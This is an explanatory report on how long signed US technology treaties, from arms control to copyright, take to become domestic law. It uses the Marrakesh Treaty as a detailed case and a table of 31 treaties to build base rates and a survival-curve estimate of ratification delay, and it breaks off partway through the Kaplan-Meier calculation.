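# How Quickly Signed Technology Treaties Become Domestic Law

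## How a signed treaty becomes law in the United States

A treaty is an agreement between countries that binds them under international law. Governments have made treaties about poison gas, nuclear weapons, copyright and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Signing most modern treaties does not bind a country to them. A country becomes a party later, when it ratifies the treaty, which in practice means handing over a formal document called an instrument of ratification. Even then, its courts may be unable to enforce the treaty until the legislature passes a statute. This can take years after signing, and some signed treaties never get that far. Forecasting what will happen to a newly signed treaty therefore requires knowing how long earlier ones took and how many failed.

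The United States is a convenient country to study because its officials date and publish nearly every step. Article II of the Constitution allows the president to make treaties with the advice and consent of two thirds of the senators present. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, explains that a signature shows at most that the executive branch finds the terms satisfactory and does not commit the country to joining. Many international lawyers add that, before ratification, a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". Bradley reads that duty narrowly, as barring only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to carry out the treaty, or benefit from it, after ratification. If he is right, signing most kinds of treaty leaves a government about as free as it was before.

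### The Marrakesh Treaty, stage by stage

The Marrakesh Treaty concerns books for people who cannot read ordinary print. Publishers issue an estimated 1 to 7 percent of books in braille, large print or accessible digital files, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Marrakesh Treaty Implementation Act* (2018). Copyright law also made it hard for libraries to send such copies abroad. On June 27, 2013, member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, adopted the treaty, which requires each party to add an exception to its copyright law and to let accessible copies cross its borders. The cause was popular, and American law had contained a similar exception since 1996.

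The United States signed on October 2, 2013. The president's representatives sign treaties without a vote. A treaty can stall after signing, because no rule requires the president to send it to the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but never sent it to the Senate, apparently because it expected to lose the vote. A later president may also reject a treaty that a predecessor signed. Jimmy Carter signed an addition to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war in 1977, and ten years later Ronald Reagan announced that he would not send it to the Senate in any form.

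The president submits a signed treaty to the Senate in a step called transmittal, which took more than two years for the Marrakesh Treaty. Secretary of State John Kerry recommended transmittal on January 22, 2016, and President Barack Obama sent the treaty to the Senate on February 10. Both letters are in the U.S. Senate's *Marrakesh Treaty to Facilitate Access to Published Works* (2016). Obama asked for early action and enclosed draft legislation because the administration had found that "narrow changes" to American law would be necessary.

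The treaty then went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, as all treaties do. According to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, the committee may report a treaty favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it may do nothing. An unfinished bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the committee. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it by then, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to report it again. This happened to the women's rights convention that Carter's government signed in 1980. The committee approved it in 1994 and again in 2002, but the full Senate did not vote on consent either time.

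The Marrakesh Treaty remained with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee into a new Congress and a new presidency. The committee approved it by voice vote, without objection, on May 22, 2018, according to the committee's *The Marrakesh Treaty to Facilitate Access to Published Works* (2018).

On the floor, senators first consider the treaty's text, which they may amend, and then a "resolution of ratification", to which they may attach conditions. Amendments and conditions need a simple majority, but the resolution itself needs two thirds of the senators present. Debate can be extended at each stage, so a few opponents can take up days of floor time or force the leadership to find the votes to end debate. The Senate rarely votes a treaty down. Bradley cites a Senate list of 21 rejected treaties in all of American history, including the Treaty of Versailles and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test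 Ban Treaty. More often, supporters find that they don't have enough votes and never bring the treaty to a vote.

The Senate approved the Marrakesh Treaty on the vote of one senator. Roll Call's *With Only One Vote, McConnell Approves Treaty for the Blind* (2018) reports that Majority Leader Mitch McConnell was alone on the floor on the night of June 28, 2018, after a long debate on the farm bill, when he asked for a standing vote. He stood in favor and sat down when the chair called for opponents, which met the requirement for two thirds of those present. Roll Call explained this by the lack of any quorum requirement, whereas the Congressional Research Service describes the two-thirds vote as one taken with a quorum present. The two accounts are consistent in practice because the Senate assumes a quorum until somebody questions it. The Congressional Record (2018) shows that a senator had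 done so earlier that evening, and that McConnell had the roll call stopped by unanimous consent. He also needed unanimous consent to skip the treaty's preliminary stages. If any senator had objected, the treaty would have had to compete for floor time.

Moments later the Senate passed the implementing legislation, again by unanimous consent. A statute needs a majority in each house and the president's signature, so the House of Representatives, which has no vote on the treaty itself, also had to pass the bill. It did so on September 25, and Donald Trump signed the bill on October 9, 2018. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Understanding the Marrakesh Treaty Implementation Act* (2020) that the country could join the treaty only after bringing its own law into line. As long as the executive branch follows that order, the House can delay ratification, even after the Senate has approved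 it, by not acting on the implementing bill.

The changes were modest. The U.S. Congress, in the *Marrakesh Treaty Implementation Act* (2018), widened the existing exception from nondramatic literary works to all literary works and printed music, redefined who may benefit, and added a new section 121A on exports and imports. (The Act also misdates the treaty by a day, to June 28, 2013, a small warning to anyone who collects treaty dates from a single document.)

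Senate consent and a statute do not make the United States a party to a treaty. The president must also ratify it, and may decline to. Trump signed the papers for the Marrakesh Treaty on January 28, 2019, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's notice *United States Ratifies Marrakesh Treaty* (2019). WIPO's *Marrakesh Notification No. 52* (2019) reports that the United States deposited its instrument on February 8 and that the treaty would enter into force for it on May 8. The treaty had been in force for its first twenty parties since September 30, 2016. No one votes at this stage, but a treaty that needs a minimum number of parties can stall here if too few governments ratify, even if some act quickly.

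Regulations usually come last, when an agency writes detailed rules under the statute without a vote in Congress. Here, Congress specified that section 121A gives no federal agency a basis for regulation and left libraries to set their own practices. The Library of Congress still had to change the rules for its national lending service for blind and print-disabled readers. A separate 2019 statute gave it the power to supply foreign libraries. The Library's *Amendments Regarding International Service* (2020) opened the service to institutions in Marrakesh countries on July 28, 2020, for online delivery only. The Library's *Loans of Library Materials for Blind and Other Print-Disabled Persons* (2021) adopted the Act's definition of an eligible reader in February 2021 and ended the requirement that a medical doctor certify people with reading disabilities.

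| Stage | Who acts | Vote | Marrakesh date | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | President's representative | None | Oct 2, 2013 | 0 |
| Transmittal | President | None | Feb 10, 2016 | 861 |
| Committee approval | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Majority | May 22, 2018 | 1,693 |
| Advice and consent | Senate | Two thirds of those present | June 28, 2018 | 1,730 |
| Implementing legislation | Both houses, then president | Majority in each house | Oct 9, 2018 | 1,833 |
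| Ratification | President, by deposit with WIPO | None | Feb 8, 2019 | 1,955 |
| Entry into force for the US | Follows from the deposit | None | May 8, 2019 | 2,044 |
| First regulation | Library of Congress | None | July 28, 2020 | 2,491 |

The United States ratified the treaty five years and four months after signing it, and 88 percent of that time passed before the Senate voted. The formal work was quick. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the implementing bill on March 15, 2018, the Judiciary Committee approved it 20 to 0, and it became law 208 days after its introduction. The Copyright Office attributes the delay to the general slowness of legislation and to consultations with publishers, libraries and organizations of blind people. That explanation is plausible, but the Office took part in the process. Hardly anyone in Washington opposed the treaty, and nearly all the delay fell in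 periods when no vote was pending.

### Why ratification may leave domestic law unchanged

The Marrakesh rules became American law before the treaty bound the United States. The Act set no later starting date, so the new copyright exceptions applied from October 2018, four months before the United States deposited its ratification. A treaty can also bind the country without being enforceable in U.S. courts.

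The leading case began with the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969. It requires police to tell detained foreigners that they may ask their consulate for help. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between countries, found that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners this, and held that each was entitled to a review of conviction and sentence. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. One of the 51, José Ernesto Medellín, who had been sentenced to death for murder in Texas, asked for his review. The Texas court refused because state law limited repeat petitions.

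In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas, with Chief Justice John Roberts writing for five of the six justices in the majority. Roberts wrote that an international commitment becomes binding domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the country ratifies it on that basis. He found no such intention in the treaties behind the International Court of Justice judgment at issue. Under the United Nations Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the court's decisions, which the majority read as a promise that a government's political branches would act in the future. The Charter's only remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States holds a veto. Medellín's lawyers also could not name any country whose own courts treat these judgments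 as binding.

The Court also rejected Bush's order. The majority held that it is up to Congress to turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, and that a president cannot use such a treaty to override state law. The president may still pursue compliance by other lawful means. The United States therefore owed Mexico the reviews under international law, but no American court would order Medellín's.

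Before 2008 the Senate did not routinely state whether a treaty was self-executing. The Foreign Relations Committee now considers a clear statement warranted, citing *Medellín*, and the Senate includes it as a declaration in the resolution of ratification. Senators may also attach reservations, which change what the United States takes on, and understandings, which set out how it interprets a provision. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. For Marrakesh the Senate added a single sentence declaring that the treaty is not self-executing, the view Kerry had given in 2016. Four weeks later it approved extradition treaties with Serbia and Kosovo and maritime boundary treaties with Kiribati and Micronesia, declaring all of them self-executing, according to a footnote in *Congress Passes Legislation Implementing the Marrakesh Treaty*.

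The declaration determines which date to collect when measuring delay. A self-executing treaty reaches the domestic law stage, the point at which someone can enforce its duties inside the country, when it enters into force. A treaty with the Marrakesh declaration reaches that stage only through a statute or regulations.

### Four forms of agreement

International lawyers call any binding agreement between countries a treaty, but American lawyers use the word more narrowly. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a legal guide for members of Congress, sorts these agreements by the source of the president's authority to make them.

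An Article II treaty is a binding agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators present consent. The Marrakesh Treaty is an example. The United States has traditionally used this form for mutual defense, extradition and arms control.

A congressional-executive agreement is a binding agreement that both houses of Congress authorize by ordinary legislation, before or after it is negotiated. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form.

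A sole executive agreement is a binding agreement that the president makes under their own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example.

A non-binding instrument is a political commitment that creates no legal duty, although breaking it may have moral or diplomatic consequences. The best-known example is the Helsinki Accords on security and human rights, which thirty-five nations signed in 1975.

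Presidents also make some executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of U.S. international agreements are executive agreements of some kind, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and can therefore move faster. Delays measured on Article II treaties thus apply to the minority of agreements that take the longest constitutional route.

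### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. If the United States had signed 100 comparable treaties and ratified 60 of them within ten years, the base rate for ratification within ten years would be 60 percent.

Governments have signed few binding agreements about AI, all of them recently. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature only in September 2024. A record this short is a poor guide to how often the United States will ratify such treaties. Suppose one AI treaty had been open long enough to judge, and the United States had not ratified it. A forecaster who began by treating every ratification rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would estimate the rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of ratifications and n the number of cases. That gives one third, with a 95 percent range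 from about 1 percent to 84 percent, which rules out almost nothing. With the invented 60 ratifications out of 100 cases, the same method gives about 60 percent and a range from 50 to 69. The older treaties are less like the AI treaty, but there are enough of them to narrow the range.

The other reason to start with the record is that the details of a case can mislead. In October 2013, an informed observer had good reason to expect the United States to ratify the Marrakesh Treaty quickly. The country had helped lead the negotiations, its law already came close to the text, and the beneficiaries were blind readers. Ratification still took more than five years. A forecaster who starts with the record and then adjusts for such details is less likely to be misled by them.

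Bradley cites a compilation of more than 400 treaties that the United States signed between 1776 and 1976 but did not ratify. Without the total number of treaties signed in that period, this figure does not give a failure rate. Counts of unratified treaties can also include some that are ratified later. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925 and ratified it in 1975, so any count made between those years would have listed it among the failures.

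## Choosing comparable treaties and collecting their dates

A researcher first has to decide which events mark the start and end of the delay, and which past treaties are similar enough to include in the reference class. These choices can change the answer by years. For example, the fifty years the United States took to ratify the Geneva Protocol might be counted as a delay, treated as a failure, or left out.

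### Starting and stopping the clock

The wait begins at signature because forecasters usually ask about agreements that governments have just signed. A treaty may open for signature long before a particular government signs it. The Convention on Biological Diversity opened in June 1992, but the United States signed it on June 4, 1993, the last day allowed, so using the opening date would add a year to the measured wait.

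Amendments need a different starting point because governments do not sign them. The parties to the original treaty adopt an amendment at a conference, and each government then ratifies it. The table below includes only one amendment, to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Its starting date is July 8, 2005, when the parties adopted it.

Some treaties have two plausible signature dates. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in July 1974. Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, recounts that many senators doubted the United States could measure Soviet tests from a distance. The Senate held no vote and called for new talks, and the two governments signed new verification protocols in 1990. The United States ratified the package that December. Ratification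 took six months counting from the protocols, or more than sixteen years counting from the original treaty. The longer figure is the right one here because a forecaster in 1974 would have wanted to know when the treaty just signed would bind the United States.

The measured period ends at ratification, dated by the deposit or exchange of the instrument of ratification. Presidents sign the instrument earlier, sometimes by months. Lyndon Johnson signed the instrument for the Outer Space Treaty on May 24, 1967, but the United States did not deposit it until October 10, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Gerald Ford signed the instrument for the Biological Weapons Convention on January 22, 1975. In remarks included in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he explained that the deposit would take place once Britain and the Soviet Union had finished their own procedures. That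 took another nine weeks.

Deposit dates include some delay that the US government did not cause, but they mark the act that commits the country, and depositaries publish them. Richard Nixon signed the instrument for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. He announced that the treaty "has become the law of the land" only at the deposit ceremony the following March (Nixon, 1970, *Remarks at a Ceremony Marking the Ratification and Entry Into Force*).

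Published figures for how long treaties take often come without a start date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, put Senate action at six weeks for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, four months for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and over a year for the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and sent it to the Senate in late January 1988, and the Senate consented in late May, so four months fits a count from transmittal. START I reached the Senate only ten months before the vote, so "over a year" fits a count from signature. The nonproliferation analyst Henry Sokolski told PBS that the INF Treaty took five months. Each figure is defensible alone, but they shouldn't be averaged because they seem to count from different dates.

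Official lists can be misleading too. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page gives June 28, 2018 as the date of the last action on the Marrakesh Treaty, but that was the day of the Senate vote, 225 days before the United States ratified the treaty.

### A rule for which treaties count

A treaty qualifies for the table if the United States signed it in 1963 or later, it goes through the Senate under Article II, and its main duty restricts, protects or regulates a technology. Weapons bans restrict a technology, patent and copyright treaties protect the rights of people who make or use one, and agreements on nuclear accidents, toxic chemicals and satellites regulate one.

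The table starts in the year of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the first treaty devoted to nuclear testing. This leaves out the Geneva Protocol, whose fifty-year wait would be the longest completed one. A forecaster who thinks the Senate of the 1920s is still relevant could reasonably include it.

The rule covers only treaties the United States has signed, so it excludes some important ones, such as the 1997 Ottawa Treaty against antipersonnel landmines and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The resulting base rate therefore does not measure the chance that the United States will join any treaty other governments write.

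The Convention on Biological Diversity is one of the doubtful cases. It is mainly about conserving species and ecosystems, but it stays in because its provisions on access to genetic resources and the sharing of biotechnology deal with technology directly. Without it, the share ratified would rise from 25 of 31 to 25 of 30.

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) uses the broadest alternative set of treaties. It covers 352 multilateral treaties, on all subjects, that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent. About three quarters were ratified. On average, presidents took about two years to send a treaty to the Senate, and the Senate took about two more to consent.

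Kelley and Pevehouse left out bilateral treaties because most are routine. Of those that presidents sent to the Senate between 1967 and 2011, 88 percent fell into five categories, such as tax and extradition, and the Senate often approves several of them in one vote. Nuclear weapons treaties between Washington and Moscow were not routine, so the table includes them.

Finding every eligible treaty is difficult. Kelley and Pevehouse reported that no list existed of treaties that the United States had signed but never sent to the Senate. To make one, they searched the databases of the United Nations and other bodies for agreements that the country had signed but not joined, compared the results with two other lists, and asked the State Department which agreements were meant for the Senate. They found that 32 of 352 treaties, or 9 percent, had never been sent. All 31 treaties in the table below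 reached the Senate, so the table probably understates how often signed treaties fail.

### The dates of 31 treaties

The table lists arms control treaties first, then those on nuclear safety and security, chemicals and the environment, information and patents, and space. The months run from signature to the deposit or exchange of the American instrument, counting 30.44 days as a month. IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

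| Treaty | What it does | Signed | Senate consent | US ratification | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Bans nuclear tests in air, space and water | Aug 5, 1963 | Sept 24, 1963 | Oct 10, 1963 | 2.2 |
| Outer Space | Bans nuclear weapons in orbit | Jan 27, 1967 | Apr 25, 1967 | Oct 10, 1967 | 8.4 |
| Non-Proliferation | Limits the spread of nuclear weapons | July 1, 1968 | Mar 13, 1969 | Mar 5, 1970 | 20.1 |
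| Seabed | Bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Feb 11, 1971 | Feb 15, 1972 | May 18, 1972 | 15.2 |
| Biological Weapons | Bans germ and toxin weapons | Apr 10, 1972 | Dec 16, 1974 | Mar 26, 1975 | 35.5 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | Limits US and Soviet missile defenses | May 26, 1972 | Aug 3, 1972 | Oct 3, 1972 | 4.3 |
| Threshold Test Ban | Caps underground nuclear tests | July 3, 1974 | Sept 25, 1990 | Dec 11, 1990 | 197.3 |
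| Environmental Modification | Bans altering the environment as a weapon | May 18, 1977 | Nov 28, 1979 | Jan 17, 1980 | 32.0 |
| SALT II | Limits US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | June 18, 1979 | No vote | None | Not ratified |
| INF | Bans US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | Dec 8, 1987 | May 27, 1988 | June 1, 1988 | 5.8 |
| START I | Cuts US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms | July 31, 1991 | Oct 1, 1992 | Dec 5, 1994 | 40.2 |
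| Chemical Weapons | Bans chemical weapons | Jan 13, 1993 | Apr 24, 1997 | Apr 25, 1997 | 51.4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Bans all nuclear explosions | Sept 24, 1996 | Refused Oct 13, 1999 | None | Not ratified |
| New START | Cuts US and Russian long-range nuclear arms | Apr 8, 2010 | Dec 22, 2010 | Feb 5, 2011 | 10.0 |
| Early Notification | Requires warning of nuclear accidents | Sept 26, 1986 | Sept 1988 | Sept 19, 1988 | 23.8 |
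| Physical Protection Amendment | Requires security at civilian nuclear sites | July 8, 2005 (adopted) | Sept 25, 2008 | July 31, 2015 | 120.7 |
| Nuclear Terrorism | Requires states to criminalize nuclear terrorism | Sept 14, 2005 | Sept 25, 2008 | Sept 30, 2015 | 120.5 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Widens nuclear inspections | June 12, 1998 | Mar 31, 2004 | Jan 6, 2009 | 126.9 |
| Supplementary Compensation | Pools funds for victims of nuclear accidents | Sept 29, 1997 | Aug 3, 2006 | May 21, 2008 | 127.7 |
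| Montreal | Phases out chemicals that destroy ozone | Sept 16, 1987 | Mar 14, 1988 | Apr 21, 1988 | 7.2 |
| Basel | Controls trade in hazardous waste | Mar 22, 1990 | Aug 11, 1992 | None | Not ratified |
| Biological Diversity | Conserves species, governs genetic resources | June 4, 1993 | No vote | None | Not ratified |
| Rotterdam | Requires importers' consent for listed chemicals | Sept 11, 1998 | No vote | None | Not ratified |
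| Stockholm | Restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals | May 23, 2001 | No vote | None | Not ratified |
| Patent Cooperation | Creates a single international patent filing | June 19, 1970 | Oct 30, 1973 | Nov 26, 1975 | 65.2 |
| WIPO Copyright | Adapts copyright to digital networks | Apr 12, 1997 | Oct 21, 1998 | Sept 14, 1999 | 29.1 |
| Budapest Cybercrime | Defines computer crimes, aids police cooperation | Nov 23, 2001 | Aug 3, 2006 | Sept 29, 2006 | 58.2 |
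| Patent Law | Simplifies the formalities of patent filing | June 2, 2000 | Dec 7, 2007 | Sept 18, 2013 | 159.5 |
| Marrakesh | Eases copying of books for blind readers | Oct 2, 2013 | June 28, 2018 | Feb 8, 2019 | 64.2 |
| Liability | Makes states pay for damage by space objects | Mar 29, 1972 | Oct 6, 1972 | Oct 9, 1973 | 18.4 |
| Registration | Requires states to register space objects | Jan 24, 1975 | June 21, 1976 | Sept 15, 1976 | 19.7 |

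The older arms treaties are the easiest to check because official texts often print every American date at the top. NTI's *PTBT Treaty Text*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, does this for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the UK government's *Banning nuclear tests 1963 Status list* confirms the signature and the deposit. The State Department Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* and the National Academies Press reprint of the Biological Weapons Convention also print the American dates at the top.

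For most other treaties, a researcher has to combine the depositary's list of parties with the Senate's record. The United Nations keeps the lists for most of the chemical and environmental treaties, the IAEA for the nuclear safety agreements, WIPO for the patent and copyright treaties, and the Council of Europe for the Budapest convention. For the Senate's record, Congress.gov holds treaty documents from 1975 onward, plus earlier treaties that were still pending that year, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. It therefore omits the Senate's work on the Limited Test Ban and Outer Space treaties, which a researcher has to find in printed volumes.

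Comparing sources catches small errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022) gives April 10, 2010 as the signing date of New START. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, and NTI's *New START Treaty* both give April 8, the day Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in Prague. An error of two days hardly affects a base rate, but a wrong year would matter.

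Six treaties took less than a year from signature to ratification. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was the fastest, at 66 days, followed by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Outer Space Treaty and New START. All but the Montreal Protocol concern nuclear weapons or defenses against them. Before the Senate voted on New START, Sokolski told PBS that ratification even as late as February 2011 would be among the quickest in history. New START was ratified on February 5, 2011, making it the sixth fastest of the 25 ratified treaties in the table.

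Another six took ten years or more. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was the slowest, followed by the Patent Law Treaty, a technical agreement about paperwork. The other four, all nuclear safety and security agreements, took between 120 and 128 months, and none faced the kind of public fight that surrounded the arms treaties.

The Senate voted on some treaties early in the process. About two thirds of the Physical Protection Amendment's wait came after the vote, compared with 12 percent of the Marrakesh Treaty's. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention, the Patent Law Treaty and the IAEA Additional Protocol also took more than four and a half years to get from Senate consent to ratification, largely because Congress passed the necessary statutes later. Measuring only up to the Senate vote would make these treaties look faster than they were.

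The United States never ratified the remaining six. SALT II can no longer be ratified because Jimmy Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and its term would have ended in 1985. Woolf notes that Reagan nevertheless pledged to respect its central limits, so an unratified treaty can still affect what governments do.

The other five are censored cases, meaning treaties still unratified when the data end, so only their minimum delay is known. By December 2026 that minimum was 25 years for the Stockholm Convention, 28 for Rotterdam, 30 for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 33 for Biological Diversity and 36 for Basel. All five exceed the longest completed delay in the table. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention in 1992, but no president has ratified it since.

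### The case for narrower classes

A reference class can be too broad. In 2015, critics of the Iran nuclear agreement cited a tally showing that Congress had rejected 22 treaties in American history and blocked another 108 by refusing to vote. Woolf pointed out that many of these were economic and commercial agreements with friendly countries. When she counted only agreements that limited American weapons or military activities, she found around 20 that the United States had signed in 60 years. The Senate had voted down one of them and did not vote on three others at a time when it would probably have rejected them. Two of those three, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, later won consent.

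The same reasoning could lead a forecaster to use only treaties between Washington and Moscow. An agreement that capped the training of the most powerful AI systems would have to bind rival military powers that do not trust each other, and these treaties come closest to that situation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists further parallels. In both fields, inspectors have to check technology with civilian as well as military uses, keep secrets safe and outwit well-funded adversaries. But Baker notes that governments had treated AI security as a fairly low priority, so they were probably less willing to accept costly inspections, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

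This class is small. The table has only six treaties between the two powers, of which the United States ratified five. By the method described earlier, that gives an estimated 75 percent chance of ratification, with a 95 percent range from 42 to 96. All 31 treaties together give 79 percent, with a range from 64 to 91. The two estimates are close, but the one from the smaller class is much less certain. The five ratified treaties also varied widely in speed, taking between 4 and 197 months. The class has also stopped growing. Masters and Baumgartner note in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* that New START, the last bilateral treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arms, expired in February 2026.

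Agreements on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, make up a somewhat wider class. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five such cases: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive goods. These cases suit a study of how to design institutions, but they would make a poor base rate for ratification. The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a binding treaty, so governments never had to ratify it. Also, people who study how institutions work naturally choose ones that came into existence.

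Splitting the table by subject shows larger differences than these. The United States ratified only one of the five treaties on chemicals and the environment, the Montreal Protocol. It ratified all five on nuclear safety and security, but four of those took about a decade. The five on information and patents took a median of 64 months, and the United States ratified both space treaties within 20 months. These patterns are only hints for a forecaster, because each group has just two to five treaties.

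For a new treaty, the date of signature matters more than any of these subjects. Of the 31 treaties, the 15 from before 1990 had a median wait of about 20 months, and the 16 that the United States signed from 1990 onward had a median of about 124 months. Both medians count unratified treaties as having waited longer than any ratified one. Part of the gap comes from the mix of subjects, since four of the slow nuclear safety agreements fall in the later group. Even without those four, the later median would be more than five years.

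A forecaster in 2026 should therefore be wary of expecting a new treaty to move as fast as the Cold War treaties did, including the ones that look most like an AI agreement. The full set of 31 is still the best starting point, because only it is large enough to give a usable range. The split by date is the most important check on it, and anyone who forecasts from the fast early cases needs a reason to expect those conditions to return.

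### Errors that distort the table

The easiest mistake is to list only ratified treaties, and relying on the State Department's annual *Treaties in Force* makes it more likely. That publication covers only agreements in force for the United States when it appears, so it omits every unratified treaty, along with ratified ones that have since ended, such as the INF Treaty. Even a researcher who found all 25 ratified treaties in the table would calculate a success rate of 100 percent and a median wait of 32 months. Including the six unratified treaties raises the median to 51 months. Listing only treaties that reached the Senate is a milder version of the error. The U.S. Senate's *How to research treaties* correctly notes that senators have historically approved the vast majority of treaties submitted to them, but that record excludes the ones that presidents held back.

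Picking famous treaties causes a different problem, because people remember treaties that caused a fight or changed the world and forget ones like the Patent Law Treaty. The 31 treaties in the table come from five fields and are also a selection, since others meet the rule for inclusion.

The Congressional Research Service catalogue lists several treaties missing from the sample. START II, which would have banned long-range land-based missiles with multiple warheads, won Senate consent in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*, but never entered into force. The United States also signed protocols to the treaties that created nuclear-weapon-free zones in Africa and the South Pacific, and had ratified neither set by 2022. Two other missing treaties did enter into force, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 after about a year and the Peaceful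 Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 after more than fourteen. Adding these five would raise the unratified share from 19 percent to 25 percent, close to what Kelley and Pevehouse found for multilateral treaties of all kinds. A complete search would find more ratified and unratified treaties, so 19 percent is a rough figure and probably too low.

Including executive agreements makes the process look much faster, because many of them take effect on the day they are signed. The 1993 agreement for the United States to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, for example, was signed and took effect on February 18. The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow also took effect at signing. So did the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war, the 1987 agreement on nuclear risk reduction centers and the 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches. Adding these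 five to the table would cut the median wait from 51 months to about 34. The lower median would describe neither group, since these agreements had no wait and a treaty that needs approval from two thirds of the Senate cannot take effect at signing.

Executive agreements belong in a forecast whenever the president might choose that form, but they need a separate estimate. Kelley and Pevehouse report that officials usually choose the form at the start of negotiations and do not change it midway. A treaty that has stalled in the Senate is therefore unlikely to reappear as an executive agreement.

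Counting negotiation time would lengthen the waits. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate, describes START I as the product of ten years of often difficult negotiations. Including them would turn a wait of 40 months into one of about 160. Someone asking when a proposed treaty will become binding does need to allow for the talks, but the table can't be used to estimate their length because it includes only negotiations that succeeded. Talks on a treaty to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, for instance, have stalled for years in the United Nations' Conference on Disarmament, so there is no signature date to record. Estimating the length of the negotiating stage would require a separate list that includes failed talks.

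## Estimating the chance of ratification over time

A forecaster usually needs to know how likely the United States is to ratify a newly signed treaty by a certain date. A survival curve combines the share of treaties eventually ratified with the delay before ratification, neither of which is enough alone. It gives the estimated share of treaties still unratified at each time after signature.

### Why an average misleads

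The average time to Senate approval is a poor estimate of how long a newly signed treaty will take, because it leaves out treaties that were never approved. In Kelley and Pevehouse's dataset of 352 multilateral treaties, presidents sent 320 to the Senate, after a mean of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another 2.0 years on average to consent. The total of a little under four years excludes the 32 treaties that were not sent and any that the Senate did not approve.

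Delays varied widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of about 4 years for the first stage and about 4.5 for the second. Because a delay cannot be negative, a standard deviation more than twice the mean must come from many short delays and a few very long ones. The longest time to transmittal was 43 years, and the longest time from transmittal to consent was 41. The 43-year case alone accounts for about 7 percent of the average time to transmittal across all 320 treaties. By contrast, the United States signed the protocols admitting several new NATO members in March 2003, and the Senate approved them in May.

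The averages also exclude treaties that never reached a given stage, because they have no time to record for it. The United States did not ratify about 88 of the 352 treaties. Presidents never sent 32 of them to the Senate, and about 56 stalled later. A treaty's chance of ratification was therefore about 75 percent at signing and about 82 percent once it reached the Senate.

Some of those 88 may simply have needed more time, as the Geneva Protocol did.

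### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Dropping those patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, and counting them as cured would make it look milder. The standard solution, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, counts each case for as long as researchers observed it and then removes it from the count.

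For treaties, the estimate is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all ratification times up to t.

Here S(t) is the share of treaties still unratified at time t, d is the number ratified at a given time, and n is the number still unratified just before that time. Each factor is the chance that a treaty still unratified just before one ratification time stays unratified past it.

The calculation starts with all 14 arms treaties unratified. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was ratified after 2.2 months, so the first factor is 1 − 1/14, or 13/14, which leaves 92.9 percent unratified. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed at 4.3 months, when 13 treaties were still unratified, so its factor is 12/13. Multiplying 13/14 by 12/13 leaves 85.7 percent unratified.

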